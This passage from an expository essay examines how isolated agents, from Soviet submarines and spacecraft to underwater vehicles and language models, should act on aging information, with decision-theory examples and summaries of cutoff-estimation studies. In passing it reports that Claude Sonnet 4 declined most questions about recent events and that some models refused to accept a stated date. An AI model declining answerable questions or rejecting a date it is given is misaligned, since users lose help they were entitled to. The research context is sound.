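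Other evidence doesn't fully fit this account. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines sent to Cuba, doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired beside it. He said a captain could easily have taken that for an attack and dived, and he did not describe an argument over the torpedo while the boat was submerged. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), also puts the near-launch on the surface. In his account, Savitsky mistook an aircraft's flares for an attack and ordered a dive, but a man stuck in the hatch delayed him long enough for Arkhipov to notice that an American ship was signalling an apology.

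Historians also disagree about the rules. Officially the crews needed an order from Moscow to use the nuclear torpedoes, but Ketov remembered a spoken briefing before departure that allowed their use if an attack holed the hull. All these accounts date from decades later, and no log or recording has settled the matter. They do support the more modest conclusion that experienced officers with no news took signals for a possible attack, and at least one considered acting on that belief, while their government was still negotiating to avoid a war.

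### Wishes grow old too

The B-59 case shows a weakness in the fourth view. To judge what its superiors would want now, an agent needs an up-to-date picture of their situation, which an isolated agent lacks. The leadership in Moscow wanted to end the crisis that day, but Savitsky could only guess what they wanted.

James Waddell, captain of the Shenandoah, had the same difficulty. In June 1865 he read that Jefferson Davis wanted the South to fight on, so he was arguably following his president's intent when he kept fighting. But Davis had issued that call on 4 April, eighty days before Waddell read it, and Union cavalry had captured Davis on 10 May.

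Defenders of this view can answer that purposes usually change more slowly than plans. Suppose a detailed order to the underwater vehicle stops being right at a rate of 0.01 per day, while the purpose behind it changes at a rate of 0.001 per day. After thirty days, the order is still right with probability 0.74, and the purpose is unchanged with probability 0.97. If the vehicle chooses a suitable action nine times in ten when the purpose still holds, delegation succeeds with probability 0.87, compared with 0.74 for following the order.

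If the vehicle chooses well only seven times in ten, the figure is 0.68, and the operators would have done better to make it obey. At these rates, delegation is worthwhile only if the vehicle judges correctly at least about 76 per cent of the time. Operators can measure its accuracy before departure by giving it practice problems, though during a long silence it is likely to meet situations that nobody thought to include.

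The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agent that follows an old order badly will usually fail in a way its operators can imagine, but one that pursues the wrong goal skilfully may do far more damage. If the vehicle's designers gave too much weight to saving the survey data, the vehicle might force its way past the barrier at the harbour entrance, and better planning would help it find a gap. Isolation makes this worse because nobody is there to notice the first odd decision and prevent the next one.

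### Limits and a second consent

One reply is that operators need not delegate everything and can set limits that the agent may not cross, whatever it concludes about their wishes. The current American policy on autonomous weapons sets such limits on time and area. Remote Agent could plan the engine's running time freely up to 12 hours. Good limits are easy to check on board and don't depend on the agent's interpretation of the situation. For example, "never enter a harbour with a barrier across it" is a better limit than "never enter a harbour if the authorities would object".

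But a limit can fail in two ways. The software that enforces it may break, as happened when Remote Agent did not stop the engine, so a separate device should enforce the most important limits. The limit itself may also be wrong. NEAR's burn failed because the craft correctly obeyed a simple limit on sideways acceleration.

Another safeguard is to require someone else's agreement. On British missile submarines, the commander can't launch alone because other officers have to carry out parts of the procedure. Suppose each of three officers would wrongly approve a launch one time in ten. If they judge independently, all three will wrongly approve only one time in a thousand. If they share the same false belief, the chance could be close to one in ten. The officers of B-59 experienced the same heat and explosions, and they all lacked news. If Orlov's account is right, Arkhipov was a valuable check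 because he reacted differently under those same conditions.

Each extra consent required also blocks some justified actions. If each officer would approve a justified action nine times in ten, three officers deciding independently would all approve it only 73 per cent of the time. Requiring all three to agree is acceptable for a weapon that should almost never be used, but it would be a bad way to decide whether Juno should restart its engine.

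For a machine, the second consent could come from another program, but a copy of the first program would probably repeat its errors. New Horizons' operators handled a similar problem well on the ground by having two navigation teams calculate the craft's position with separate tools. The teams had to agree before the operators sent the craft a new estimate. Designers could give the underwater vehicle two separately written programs with different sensors, and allow irreversible actions only when their conclusions match.

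## When acting on old information is better than waiting

The four views differ partly because their defenders are worried about different losses. Voyager's engineers lose observations whenever an instrument sits idle, while a routine reading at the wrong moment does little harm, so carrying on suits them. Safe mode suits a craft that can drift fairly safely for a week but that one wrong command could destroy. Juno's designers planned for the craft to act alone because a pause would have lost the mission. The second view gives the vehicle only a probability, which it can't turn into a decision until somebody specifies how bad each mistake would be.

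### The act-or-wait rule

Suppose the vehicle believes with probability p that the harbour is open. Going there and finding it closed costs L, in wasted battery and perhaps a rescue. Waiting costs c per day, and contact takes D days on average. Assume that the news is accurate when it comes, that the harbour doesn't change during the wait, and that a vehicle warned of a closure avoids the loss. The expected loss from going now is then (1 − p)L, and the expected cost of waiting is cD. If the harbour is open, the vehicle gets there either way, so the value of arriving cancels out. It should act when

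(1 − p)L < cD

With L = 100, c = 2 and D = 5, the loss from waiting is 10, so the vehicle should go only while the chance that the harbour has closed is below 10 per cent. If the harbour closes at a rate of 0.01 per day and never reopens, the decay formula gives a 10 per cent chance of closure when the belief is about 10.5 days old. At 30 days the expected loss from going is 26, so the vehicle should wait.

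In general, the oldest belief worth acting on has the age

τ* = −ln(1 − cD/L)/λ

provided that cD is less than L. If waiting costs more than the mistake itself, the vehicle should act however old its belief is. Changing a single number can reverse the answer at 30 days:

| Case | Expected loss from acting at 30 days | Cost of waiting | Oldest belief worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, c = 2, D = 5 | 26 | 10 | 10.5 days |
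| Cheaper mistake (L = 30) | 8 | 10 | 41 days |
| Slower contact (D = 15) | 26 | 30 | 36 days |
| Costlier mistake (L = 1,000) | 259 | 10 | 1 day |
| Commercial port (λ about 0.00005) | 0.2 | 10 | More than 5 years |

Two people could therefore agree about the harbour and still give the vehicle opposite orders. The first and third views are each right for some rows of this table.

If closed harbours reopen at a rate of 0.02 per day, as in the earlier example, the chance that this one is closed never rises above a third, so the expected loss from going never exceeds 33. If contact would take more than about 17 days, the vehicle should go, even on a two-year-old report.

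The harbour could also close while the vehicle waits. Ignoring any reopening, an open harbour has about a 5 per cent chance of closing within five days. If arriving is worth 100, this risk lowers the expected value of waiting by nearly 4. Waiting is still better here, but acting immediately would be better if the opportunity were much more valuable or likely to vanish within days.

### Irreversible actions and option value

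Some mistakes are serious because nobody can undo them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the decision to develop a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. Developers can build next year on land they leave alone this year, but they can't restore the wilderness after building on it. If people will learn more in the meantime, leaving the land alone has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*. Postponing a project can therefore be right even when its expected benefits exceed its costs, and even for people who aren't averse to risk.

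Suppose our vehicle can release an instrument only once, outside the harbour. Releasing it gains 60 if the harbour is open and loses 100 if it is closed. At 30 days the expected gain from releasing it is 0.74 × 60 − 0.26 × 100, or about 18, which is better than never releasing it but worse than waiting for news. Waiting and then releasing it only if the harbour is open gives 44 minus the 10 lost by waiting, or 34. The news is worth 26 because it prevents a loss of 100 in 26 per cent of cases.

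According to the OECD, this extra value exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. If the vehicle could later retrieve a misplaced instrument at a total cost of 15, the expected loss would be only 4, and the vehicle should release the instrument now. If the vehicle's receiver had failed permanently, it would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related the idea to investment theory, in which a firm may do well to delay buying equipment it could not resell.

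All three conditions held aboard the Shenandoah in June 1865. Waddell had mixed reports, he was burning ships, and other vessels were likely to carry later newspapers. A pause would have let some whalers escape, a real loss if the war was still on, but he could have resumed the hunt.

An agent can often start an action and postpone the part that it can't reverse. The vehicle might set off for the harbour and surface each day to ask for news. If the harbour turns out to be closed, the vehicle loses 20 by having to travel back. The expected loss is about 5, half the loss from waiting where it is. The vehicle can put off the main decision until the last point from which it has enough battery to turn back.

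### Paying for a position fix

An agent can also check a belief. If a check takes almost no time and results in a loss of k, k replaces cD in the rule, and the check is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than k. An underwater vehicle faces this choice whenever it could surface for a position fix.

The time and risk involved in surfacing for a position fix depend on where the vehicle is. In *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Endurance and Deep-Rated Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues worked with Autosub Long Range, a British vehicle that can operate for months. It took more than three and a half hours to descend past 3,000 metres. If the climb takes as long, a return to the surface for one fix takes about seven hours in total. Heavy ship traffic makes surfacing more dangerous, and ice can make it impossible. A fix also helps less when the vehicle has an expensive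 inertial system, which reduces dead-reckoning drift from the typical 1 per cent or so of the distance travelled to only 0.1 per cent.

An underwater vehicle can also estimate its position without surfacing by matching the measured depth of the water against a map of the seabed. A later analysis of data from three missions in the Southern Ocean, the longest of which covered 195 kilometres in 77 hours, showed that this method would have kept the position error within bounds without any surfacing. The method needs a good map, so it also relies on old information, but the seabed changes very slowly.

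Underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, need position fixes far more often. *Enabling Persistent Autonomy for Underwater Gliders with Ocean Model Predictions* gives a typical error of 650 metres for each kilometre travelled off Los Angeles, where currents can be as fast as the glider. Operators there generally had gliders surface every three to six hours, which used energy and meant losing measurements. The paper proposes that a glider surface when its calculated uncertainty passes a set limit.

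A simpler rule is to limit the age of a belief. In *Deprecated/Insert/NeedGPS.xml*, a mission script that the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute now lists as deprecated, the vehicle starts for the surface three hours after its last GPS fix. If it gets no new fix within three minutes, it dives again. Vehicles more commonly surface after a fixed distance, according to *Optimizing Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Surfacing Using a Poisson Process* (Jimenez, Bays and colleagues, 2023). This can bring a vehicle up among ships, so the paper's planner uses past traffic to choose safer places. The longer a vehicle stays down, the less certain its surfacing position becomes, so delaying a fix can also make it more dangerous to get one.

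Draper's *Improving Stealth Capabilities for Undersea Vehicles* explains that military vehicles risk detection whenever they surface. DARPA's *POSYDON* programme aimed to reduce that risk with a few long-range acoustic sources that a submerged vehicle could use to find its position.

In *Dynamic programming with incomplete information to overcome navigational uncertainty* (2021), Beeler, Bellinger and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a simulated submarine steering between islands in unknown currents. The penalty was 100 for a crash and 0.45 for a position fix, so a fix was worth taking once the chance of a crash passed about 1 in 220. The submarine could also measure the current around it for a penalty of 0.1. Before each move, the program found the option with the lowest expected penalty given its uncertainty, and took a measurement if that penalty was higher than the measurement's.

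In tests on 500 random charts, a program that ignored currents crashed the submarine up to 80 per cent of the time, depending on conditions. With a suitable allowance for growing uncertainty, the submarine always reached its target as long as currents stayed below about a third of its top speed. It also used fewer resources than if it had taken both measurements before every move. Too large an allowance made things worse, because the program then judged targets near islands too dangerous to approach. In the most extreme cases it judged every move fatal, so the submarine stayed still and the current carried it into an island. The method therefore requires a reasonable guess at how fast the old information becomes unreliable.

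An underwater glider may surface without receiving new instructions. Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* that a glider floats for only five to ten minutes at a time, and bad weather can make several transfers in a row fail. When that happens, the glider follows the last instructions it received, even if they are well out of date. Human pilots can't attend every surfacing either, so the team had a planner compute a new route each time. In one North Sea deployment, this shortened the path by 9.55 per cent compared with steering straight for the goal.

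### The same choice in computing: the CAP theorem

Computer scientists have proved that a machine cut off from others must choose between giving an answer that may be wrong and giving no answer. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, concerns a service that runs on several servers. *Consistency* means that every answer is correct, as if one machine had handled all the requests in order. *Availability* means that every request eventually gets an answer. The theorem states that a service that lets people read and change shared data can't guarantee both if a *partition*, a break in the network, can stop some of its servers from exchanging messages.

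Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* contains a short proof. Suppose a server ashore and another on a ship both store the harbour's status, and the link between them fails. The harbour master then records either "open" or "closed" on the server ashore, and someone asks the ship's server for the status. The update hasn't reached the ship's server, so its state is the same in both cases and it must give the same answer. It can reply and risk being wrong, or it can never reply. Waiting gives it no new information while the link is down.

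A server also can't distinguish a broken link from a slow one, so its designers set a time limit, after which it either answers or gives up. The theorem proves that they have to choose one, but it doesn't determine which, and the drawbacks of each differ from one service to another.

Old information can be better than none in the internet's name system, which turns site names into numerical addresses. A 2020 standard by Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, allows a name server to use expired records when it can't reach the source, and suggests a limit of seven days. An old address often still works, and without one the user can't reach the site. By contrast, programs use Google's Chubby to agree on which of them controls a shared resource, so a wrong answer could do more harm than none. Chubby would stop answering if a network failure separated its servers.

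Designers can also choose something between always acting on old information and always waiting. Gilbert and Lynch describe services that tolerate data an hour old but not a day old, and an airline booking system that demands fresher data as a plane fills up, because a few unreported bookings can oversell a plane with two seats left but not one with 150. Other services set the requirement by operation, so a customer can browse an old catalogue but can't complete a purchase without current records. Our vehicle could likewise keep surveying on old information but wait for fresh news before it enters a harbour. Where a lease is possible, the vehicle doesn't have to make this choice for as long as the lease lasts.

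### News that arrives after the decision

Even fresh information ages between a decision and the action. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, October 2026) studies this delay in language-model assistants. In its example, a user asks at 13:05 for somewhere to have dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks the best-rated restaurant within walking distance. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency works at a substation, which will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The assistant's choice, though right when it was made, is therefore wrong by dinner time.

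They define a decision by six times:

1. when someone writes the evidence;
2. when someone last verifies it;
3. when the model decides;
4. the last moment at which the decision can change (19:00 in the example);
5. when the user acts on it;
6. when the result becomes known.

The age of the evidence at the moment of action is the sum of two gaps. The *freshness gap* runs from the last verification to the decision, and the *execution gap*, Δ, runs from the decision to the action. Searching for current information can reduce the freshness gap to zero. The chance that the fact still holds at the time of action can then be no higher than

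e^(−λΔ)

If an option depends on several facts that change independently, their rates add up and the ceiling is lower.

For a ten-day voyage to our harbour, the ceiling is 0.90, even if the vehicle hears that the harbour is open just before it leaves. The act-or-wait rule stays the same because the chance of a closure during the voyage adds 7 to the expected loss whether the vehicle leaves now or waits for news first. At 30 days, the totals become 33 for leaving now and 17 for waiting. Only news that reaches the vehicle during the voyage can remove the extra 7.

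Merimi and colleagues' remedy is a *decision ledger*, which stores each open decision with its times, evidence, alternatives and relevant background facts. When a news item appears, a program sends it to the three open decisions it matches best. Just before the revision deadline, the model reads what has arrived and keeps or changes its choice. The matching works better with *watch conditions*, a list of three to eight events that would spoil the plan. The model writes this list when it makes the decision, and names everything the plan depends on. For the dinner, the list would include a power cut at the substation, which was not in the original request.

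The test used 313 invented decisions in three sets, with fictional names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each decision offered a better and a worse option, and the action followed between three hours and three days later. In the hardest set, of 128 decisions, half should have changed in response to news. The relevant news might mention the option itself, something the option depended on (sometimes under another name), or something further up the chain of dependence, such as a substation. The other half should have stayed the same despite misleading news, such as a closure that ended before the activity began. The table gives the percentage of correct final decisions in this set.

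| News sent to each decision | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Notices naming the chosen option | 25 | 62.5 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Keyword match with the decision's text | 62 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100 | 93.0 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
| The same text, plus watch conditions | 92 | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
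| Every notice | 100 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Exactly the related notices | 100 | 99.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 |
| Only the decisive notices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 50 per cent in the first row follows from the design, because half the choices should stand and the model keeps every choice when it has no later news. The figure illustrates the ceiling but is not evidence of how fast real facts change.

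The other rows are more informative. Once the models received a decisive notice, they changed their choice in at least 90 per cent of cases, so finding the right notice mattered a great deal. But the weaker models also abandoned many good choices. Given exactly the related notices, Qwen3-235B made every necessary change but kept only 40.6 per cent of the decisions it should have kept. The average of those two rates is the 70.3 per cent in the table. Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B gave up every plan involving a closure that had ended before the activity started, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all.

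Scores were higher on an easier set of 75 decisions, in which the news named the option or a dependency stated in the evidence. Simple keyword matching raised accuracy from 36.0 per cent to 97.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 85.3 for Qwen3-235B. Real news is messier and not always true, and real plans may depend on things that nobody recorded. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that they assumed a constant rate of change and a single deadline. They propose testing logged decisions by real agents.

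Software agents that operate a computer from screenshots have the same problem on a much shorter timescale, because a page can change before the click lands. In a stress test in *TWS-V* (2026), an agent that looked for its target again and accepted the first new position made 18 wrong checkbox clicks. Checking the new position too prevented all 18 but required 36.4 per cent more searches of the screen. When a screenshot can't show whether an action is still valid, stricter checks stop more wrong clicks but also leave more tasks unfinished, so how strict the checks should be again depends on how much harm a wrong click would do.

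### When nobody knows the costs

An isolated agent may not have the values of L, c and D that the act-or-wait rule needs, but rough estimates are often enough. At 30 days, if waiting costs 10, the vehicle only needs to know whether a wasted trip would cost more than about 39. Operators can usually judge this before departure, and repair bills from past missions would help them check their judgment.

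The time to contact is harder, because an average can mislead. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the operators answer on day five and a 10 per cent chance that the receiver has failed and an answer will never come. The average wait is then infinite, so under the rule the vehicle should leave at once, with an expected loss of 26. If it instead waited five days and left only if nobody had answered, the expected loss would be 10 for the wait plus a tenth of 26, or about 12.6. A wait should therefore have a time limit, like the three minutes in MBARI's script. The limit could be set using logs of earlier silences, sorted by cause.

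The rule works worst for very rare disasters. If a mistake would do 100,000 times as much harm as waiting, the vehicle should act only if the chance of that mistake is below 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, operators would need about 300,000 similar voyages without a disaster. They can also study near misses or estimate the chance of each step that would lead to the disaster, but a wrong guess about one step could change the estimate tenfold. Averages are also a poor guide for people who could not survive a single such loss. They have reason to forbid the action without fresh confirmation, and to accept that the agent will sometimes wait unnecessarily.

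For ordinary losses, operators could settle much of this by experiment. They could randomly assign similar gliders to act or to seek contact when their information reaches different ages, and record the losses from each choice.

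## Whether an agent can tell how old its beliefs are

A glider can take part in such an experiment only if it can measure the age of its information. The decay formula, the lease and the command loss timer also need an elapsed time. So far we have assumed that the underwater vehicle's clock works. Suppose a power failure sets the clock back thirty days, to when the last message arrived. The report about the harbour then looks new, and the vehicle trusts it fully instead of giving it a probability of 0.74.

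### The loss of Deep Impact

NASA's Deep Impact probe sent an impactor into a comet in July 2005. NASA planned for the mission to last six months, but the probe was still observing comets eight years later. By then its team contacted it only about once a week, and they last heard from it on 8 August 2013. *Deep Impact in trouble* (Lakdawalla, 2013) quotes a mission update that places the loss of contact between 11 and 14 August.

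The mission's chief scientist, Mike A'Hearn, called the fault "a Y2K problem". According to *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission* (Vergano, 2013), he explained that the fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013, which would have made the computer reboot endlessly. The date is consistent with a counter overflow, since a 32-bit counter of tenths of a second starting at the beginning of 2000 overflows on 11 August 2013.

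JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) is more cautious, describing the exact cause as unknown and a problem with "computer time tagging" as a potential cause. Such a fault could have made the craft lose control of its orientation. Its antennas would then have pointed away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun, and once the craft lost power, the cold would have ruined its battery and propulsion system. Spaceflight Now links the flaw to the mission's length. Engineers preparing a six-month mission had little reason to test dates eight years ahead.

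Ordinary clock drift matters much less. An error of two seconds a day mattered for the lease on the channel, but it has no visible effect on the probability that the harbour is open. Sudden jumps are the dangerous errors. Older GPS signals, for example, number the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then restart at 0. After this happened in April 2019, a ticket machine in Prague showed the date as 23 August. A vehicle that set its clock from a receiver with the same flaw would calculate that the harbour message came from nearly twenty years in the future. It could at least detect that error, because the calculated age of the message would be negative.

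A backward jump of twenty days would be harder to notice, because the message would look ten days old. An isolated agent should therefore compare its clock with something else that changes at a known rate. If the vehicle uses about 2 per cent of its battery a day and has used 60 per cent, about thirty days have passed, whatever the clock shows.

### Why a training cutoff is blurred

A language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so nothing in them shows how much time has passed since training. Even when its instructions include today's date, nobody can tell it when someone last checked the evidence for each belief, because training blends text from many years into the same weights and much of that text is undated.

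Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed in *Dated Data* (2024) how far a model's knowledge can lag behind its advertised cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, and measured how well language models predicted the text of each version. A model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

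The training data was public, so they could look for the reason. A web crawl made in 2023 collects many pages that nobody has updated for years, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Programs that remove duplicates miss many of these copies. In the data for another model, two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty survived because their footnote numbers differed.

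Two versions of a model called Pythia support this explanation. The data for one version contained three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff matched that month. The developers removed the duplicates from the other version's data, and its effective cutoff was earlier because the scattered old copies had more weight. These models are old, and developers may filter their data better today, but outsiders can seldom check because most developers keep their training data private. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify the findings.

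Even a perfectly filtered crawl would contain little about the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose half the text about an event appears within a year, and half of the remainder in each year after that. The training data would then contain half of the eventual coverage of an event from a year before the cutoff, but only about 6 per cent for an event from a month before. A model that judged its cutoff by how much it knew about each month would place the cutoff too early.

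### Measuring a cutoff from outside

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the news came out, such as what John Legend performed with two Ukrainian artists at the 2022 Grammy Awards. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and they used a statistical program to look for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

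| Model | When scores dropped | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 and January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 and December 2024 | January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | February 2023 and May 2024 | August 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for the following 22 months and 0.05 after that. A single cutoff date does not show the middle period, for which the model's knowledge of the news was incomplete. This may be because developers trained the model on a broad collection of text up to early 2023 and then on a smaller amount of later material.

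The models' own answers about their cutoffs were less accurate than the developers' dates. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its scores dropped. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to give very cautious answers about its knowledge. But September 2021 was also the advertised cutoff of early ChatGPT models, so GPT-OSS-120B may have been repeating text about those models.

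The scores measure willingness to answer as well as knowledge, because a refusal counts as a failure to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of the questions about the earliest period and 95 per cent of those about events after December 2024. If developers train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, its scores will drop at that date even if it knows the answers.

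Some developers now acknowledge that a model's knowledge may not end at a single sharp date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Anthropic distinguishes the date when a model's training data ends from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, which may be earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data ends in July 2025, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists its knowledge cutoff as February 2025.

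### The stated year and the implied year

A model's use of verb tense also contains information about when its training ended. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening words "In 1960 there" and looked at which word was likely to come next. If "was" or "were" is more likely than "is", "are" or "will", the model treats 1960 as past. They repeated the test with other years. The *implied year* is the earliest one for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

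They tested 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. Cheng and colleagues' method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Eight of the 13 implied years were too early and only one was too late, as expected if the training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff. When the prompt also named a month, the average error fell to nine months.

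Asking the models directly gave much less consistent results. The team used ten prompts, such as the start of a story about the current year. Two base models from the OLMo 2 family, with cutoffs in December 2023, gave scattered answers that averaged 2011 for one model and 2016 for the other. The most common year in their training text was 2008 in the main stage and 2010 in a later one. After training on examples of instructions and good answers, both models gave 2023 every time.

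That further training largely determined the year a model stated. When the team removed every example containing a year from the smaller model's instruction data, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the data, it answered 2223.

The team then tried to update both years by putting a line with the current year into the model's instructions. They used each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as a target. A small OLMo 2 model that they had trained with such a line stated the target year in 94.6 per cent of cases. Its implied year matched the target in only six of the 351 cases (1.7 per cent) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

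Retraining on shifted dates moved the implied year exactly to the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the model's weights could change the implied year or the stated year, but not both together. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight attempts, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

Experiments on the larger OLMo 2 model suggest why. The researchers could switch the tense of the next word by replacing a single component of the model's internal activity at the position of the year. The model seems to look up whether a year is past much as it looks up a fact about a person. The researchers found no comparable mechanism shared by different wordings of the direct question. The model learned the link between years and tenses from a huge number of ordinary sentences, and one line of instructions does little to change it.

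The 1.7 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the cutoff, and operators seldom need a model to treat 1900 as the current year. Results for nearer years were erratic, with a target of 2029 producing an implied year of 2029 and a target of 2041 producing 2024. Other models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated every target year correctly, but Qwen3.5-27B matched 53.3 per cent of them in tense and Qwen3.5-9B matched only 1.1 per cent.

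The experiment measured which words were likely to come next, and no decision depended on them. A model might write "will be" about an event that has already happened and still correctly calculate that its information is two years old when a task requires it. The result therefore doesn't show that giving a model the date is useless.

A correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that a model treats its knowledge as old. A model might answer 2026 and then describe an election held in 2025 as upcoming. Some models, including Gemini 3, have refused to accept the year even when told it. To find out whether a date changes what an agent does, researchers have to give the agent tasks in which the right action depends on the date.

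The paper also tested what the OLMo 2 models treated as current for 18 facts that change over time, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics and the most recently appointed British prime minister. The base models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff for only 4 per cent of prompts. For 81 per cent, they gave a real but older answer, comparable to naming the 2018 Olympics after training on text from 2023. Many of a model's beliefs may therefore be much older than its cutoff suggests.

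### What to assume without a date

A model with no date in its instructions and no clock to read should not assume that its training ended today. Its developers need time to finish, test and release it, and people then use it for many months. If the release comes g months after the cutoff and people use the model evenly over the next u months, the average time since the cutoff is

g + u/2

With g = 6 and u = 12, this is 12 months, and the actual figure for a given conversation is between 6 and 18 months.

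Recent gaps between cutoff and release have been shorter than six months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on 9 June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* records a launch on Amazon's service on 8 September. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with a June cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists a June cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Their release dates in the table are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, assuming that the earliest retirement date is exactly a year after release, as it is for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Where a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the gap is calculated from the middle of that month.

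| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap (months) | Average time since cutoff over 12 months of even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.8 | 10.8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4.3 | 10.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.6 | 8.6 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 3.3 | 9.3 months |
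| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4.8 | 10.8 months |

The average gap between cutoff and release is about four months, so if use is spread evenly over the twelve months after release, the average time since the cutoff is about ten months. The models' developers or hosts have promised to keep them available for at least twelve months, and some will be used for longer. Anthropic set the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. If use is spread evenly over 14 months, the average rises to 11.

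Use is unlikely to stay constant over the year. If it fell steadily to zero by the end as people moved to newer models, the average conversation would take place four months after release instead of six, and the average time since the cutoff would be eight months. But some people keep using old models. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 in its comparison of available models, although the model's reliable knowledge had ended more than 18 months earlier.

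Even a rough figure for how long after its cutoff a model is used improves its guess at the year. Suppose the cutoff is in mid-June 2026 and people use the model evenly from 4 to 16 months afterwards. Its conversations then run from mid-October 2026 to mid-October 2027, and about 79 per cent of them are in 2027. Without any other evidence, the model should guess 2027. By the same reasoning, the OLMo 2 models with a December 2023 cutoff should have answered 2024. Their answer of 2023 was a good estimate of when their training data ended, but it would almost always be wrong in use.

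This calculation starts from the true cutoff, but a model may place its own cutoff too early. If Grok-4 had added ten months to its answer of November 2023, it would have got September 2024, which is two months before its stated cutoff and before anyone could have used it. A model should move its cutoff estimate later before adding the time since release. Developers can make this adjustment unnecessary by including the cutoff in the model's instructions.

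For many facts, assuming that no time has passed causes a larger error than not knowing the exact date. For example, a fact with a change rate of 0.05 per month still holds after ten months with probability 0.61. Averaging over every elapsed time from 4 to 16 months gives 0.62, while assuming that no time has passed gives 1.

The exact date matters much more for scheduled events. If an election was due nine months after the cutoff, there is a 58 per cent chance that it has already happened, which is close to no information. A single line giving today's date would settle whether the election was due by now.

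In some domains, Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months before its March 2026 cutoff. With an average of ten months since the cutoff, its beliefs in those domains would be about two years old.

### Whether training could improve the estimate

Developers can probably train a model to give a plausible year, since the OLMo 2 experiments trained models to output years as far off as 2223. But a model that has memorised "2027" will give the same answer in 2029. A good estimate should change with evidence in the conversation. If a user mentions a file created in March 2028, for example, the present is probably no earlier than that.

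To test whether a model can learn this, developers could take several models of the same design with cutoffs six months apart. They would train the older ones to assign a probability to each possible month, using real requests with explicit dates removed. They would then test the method on a model with a later cutoff, using requests from months that no training example covered. Some requests would contain indirect clues, such as the name of a new product, and others would contain none.

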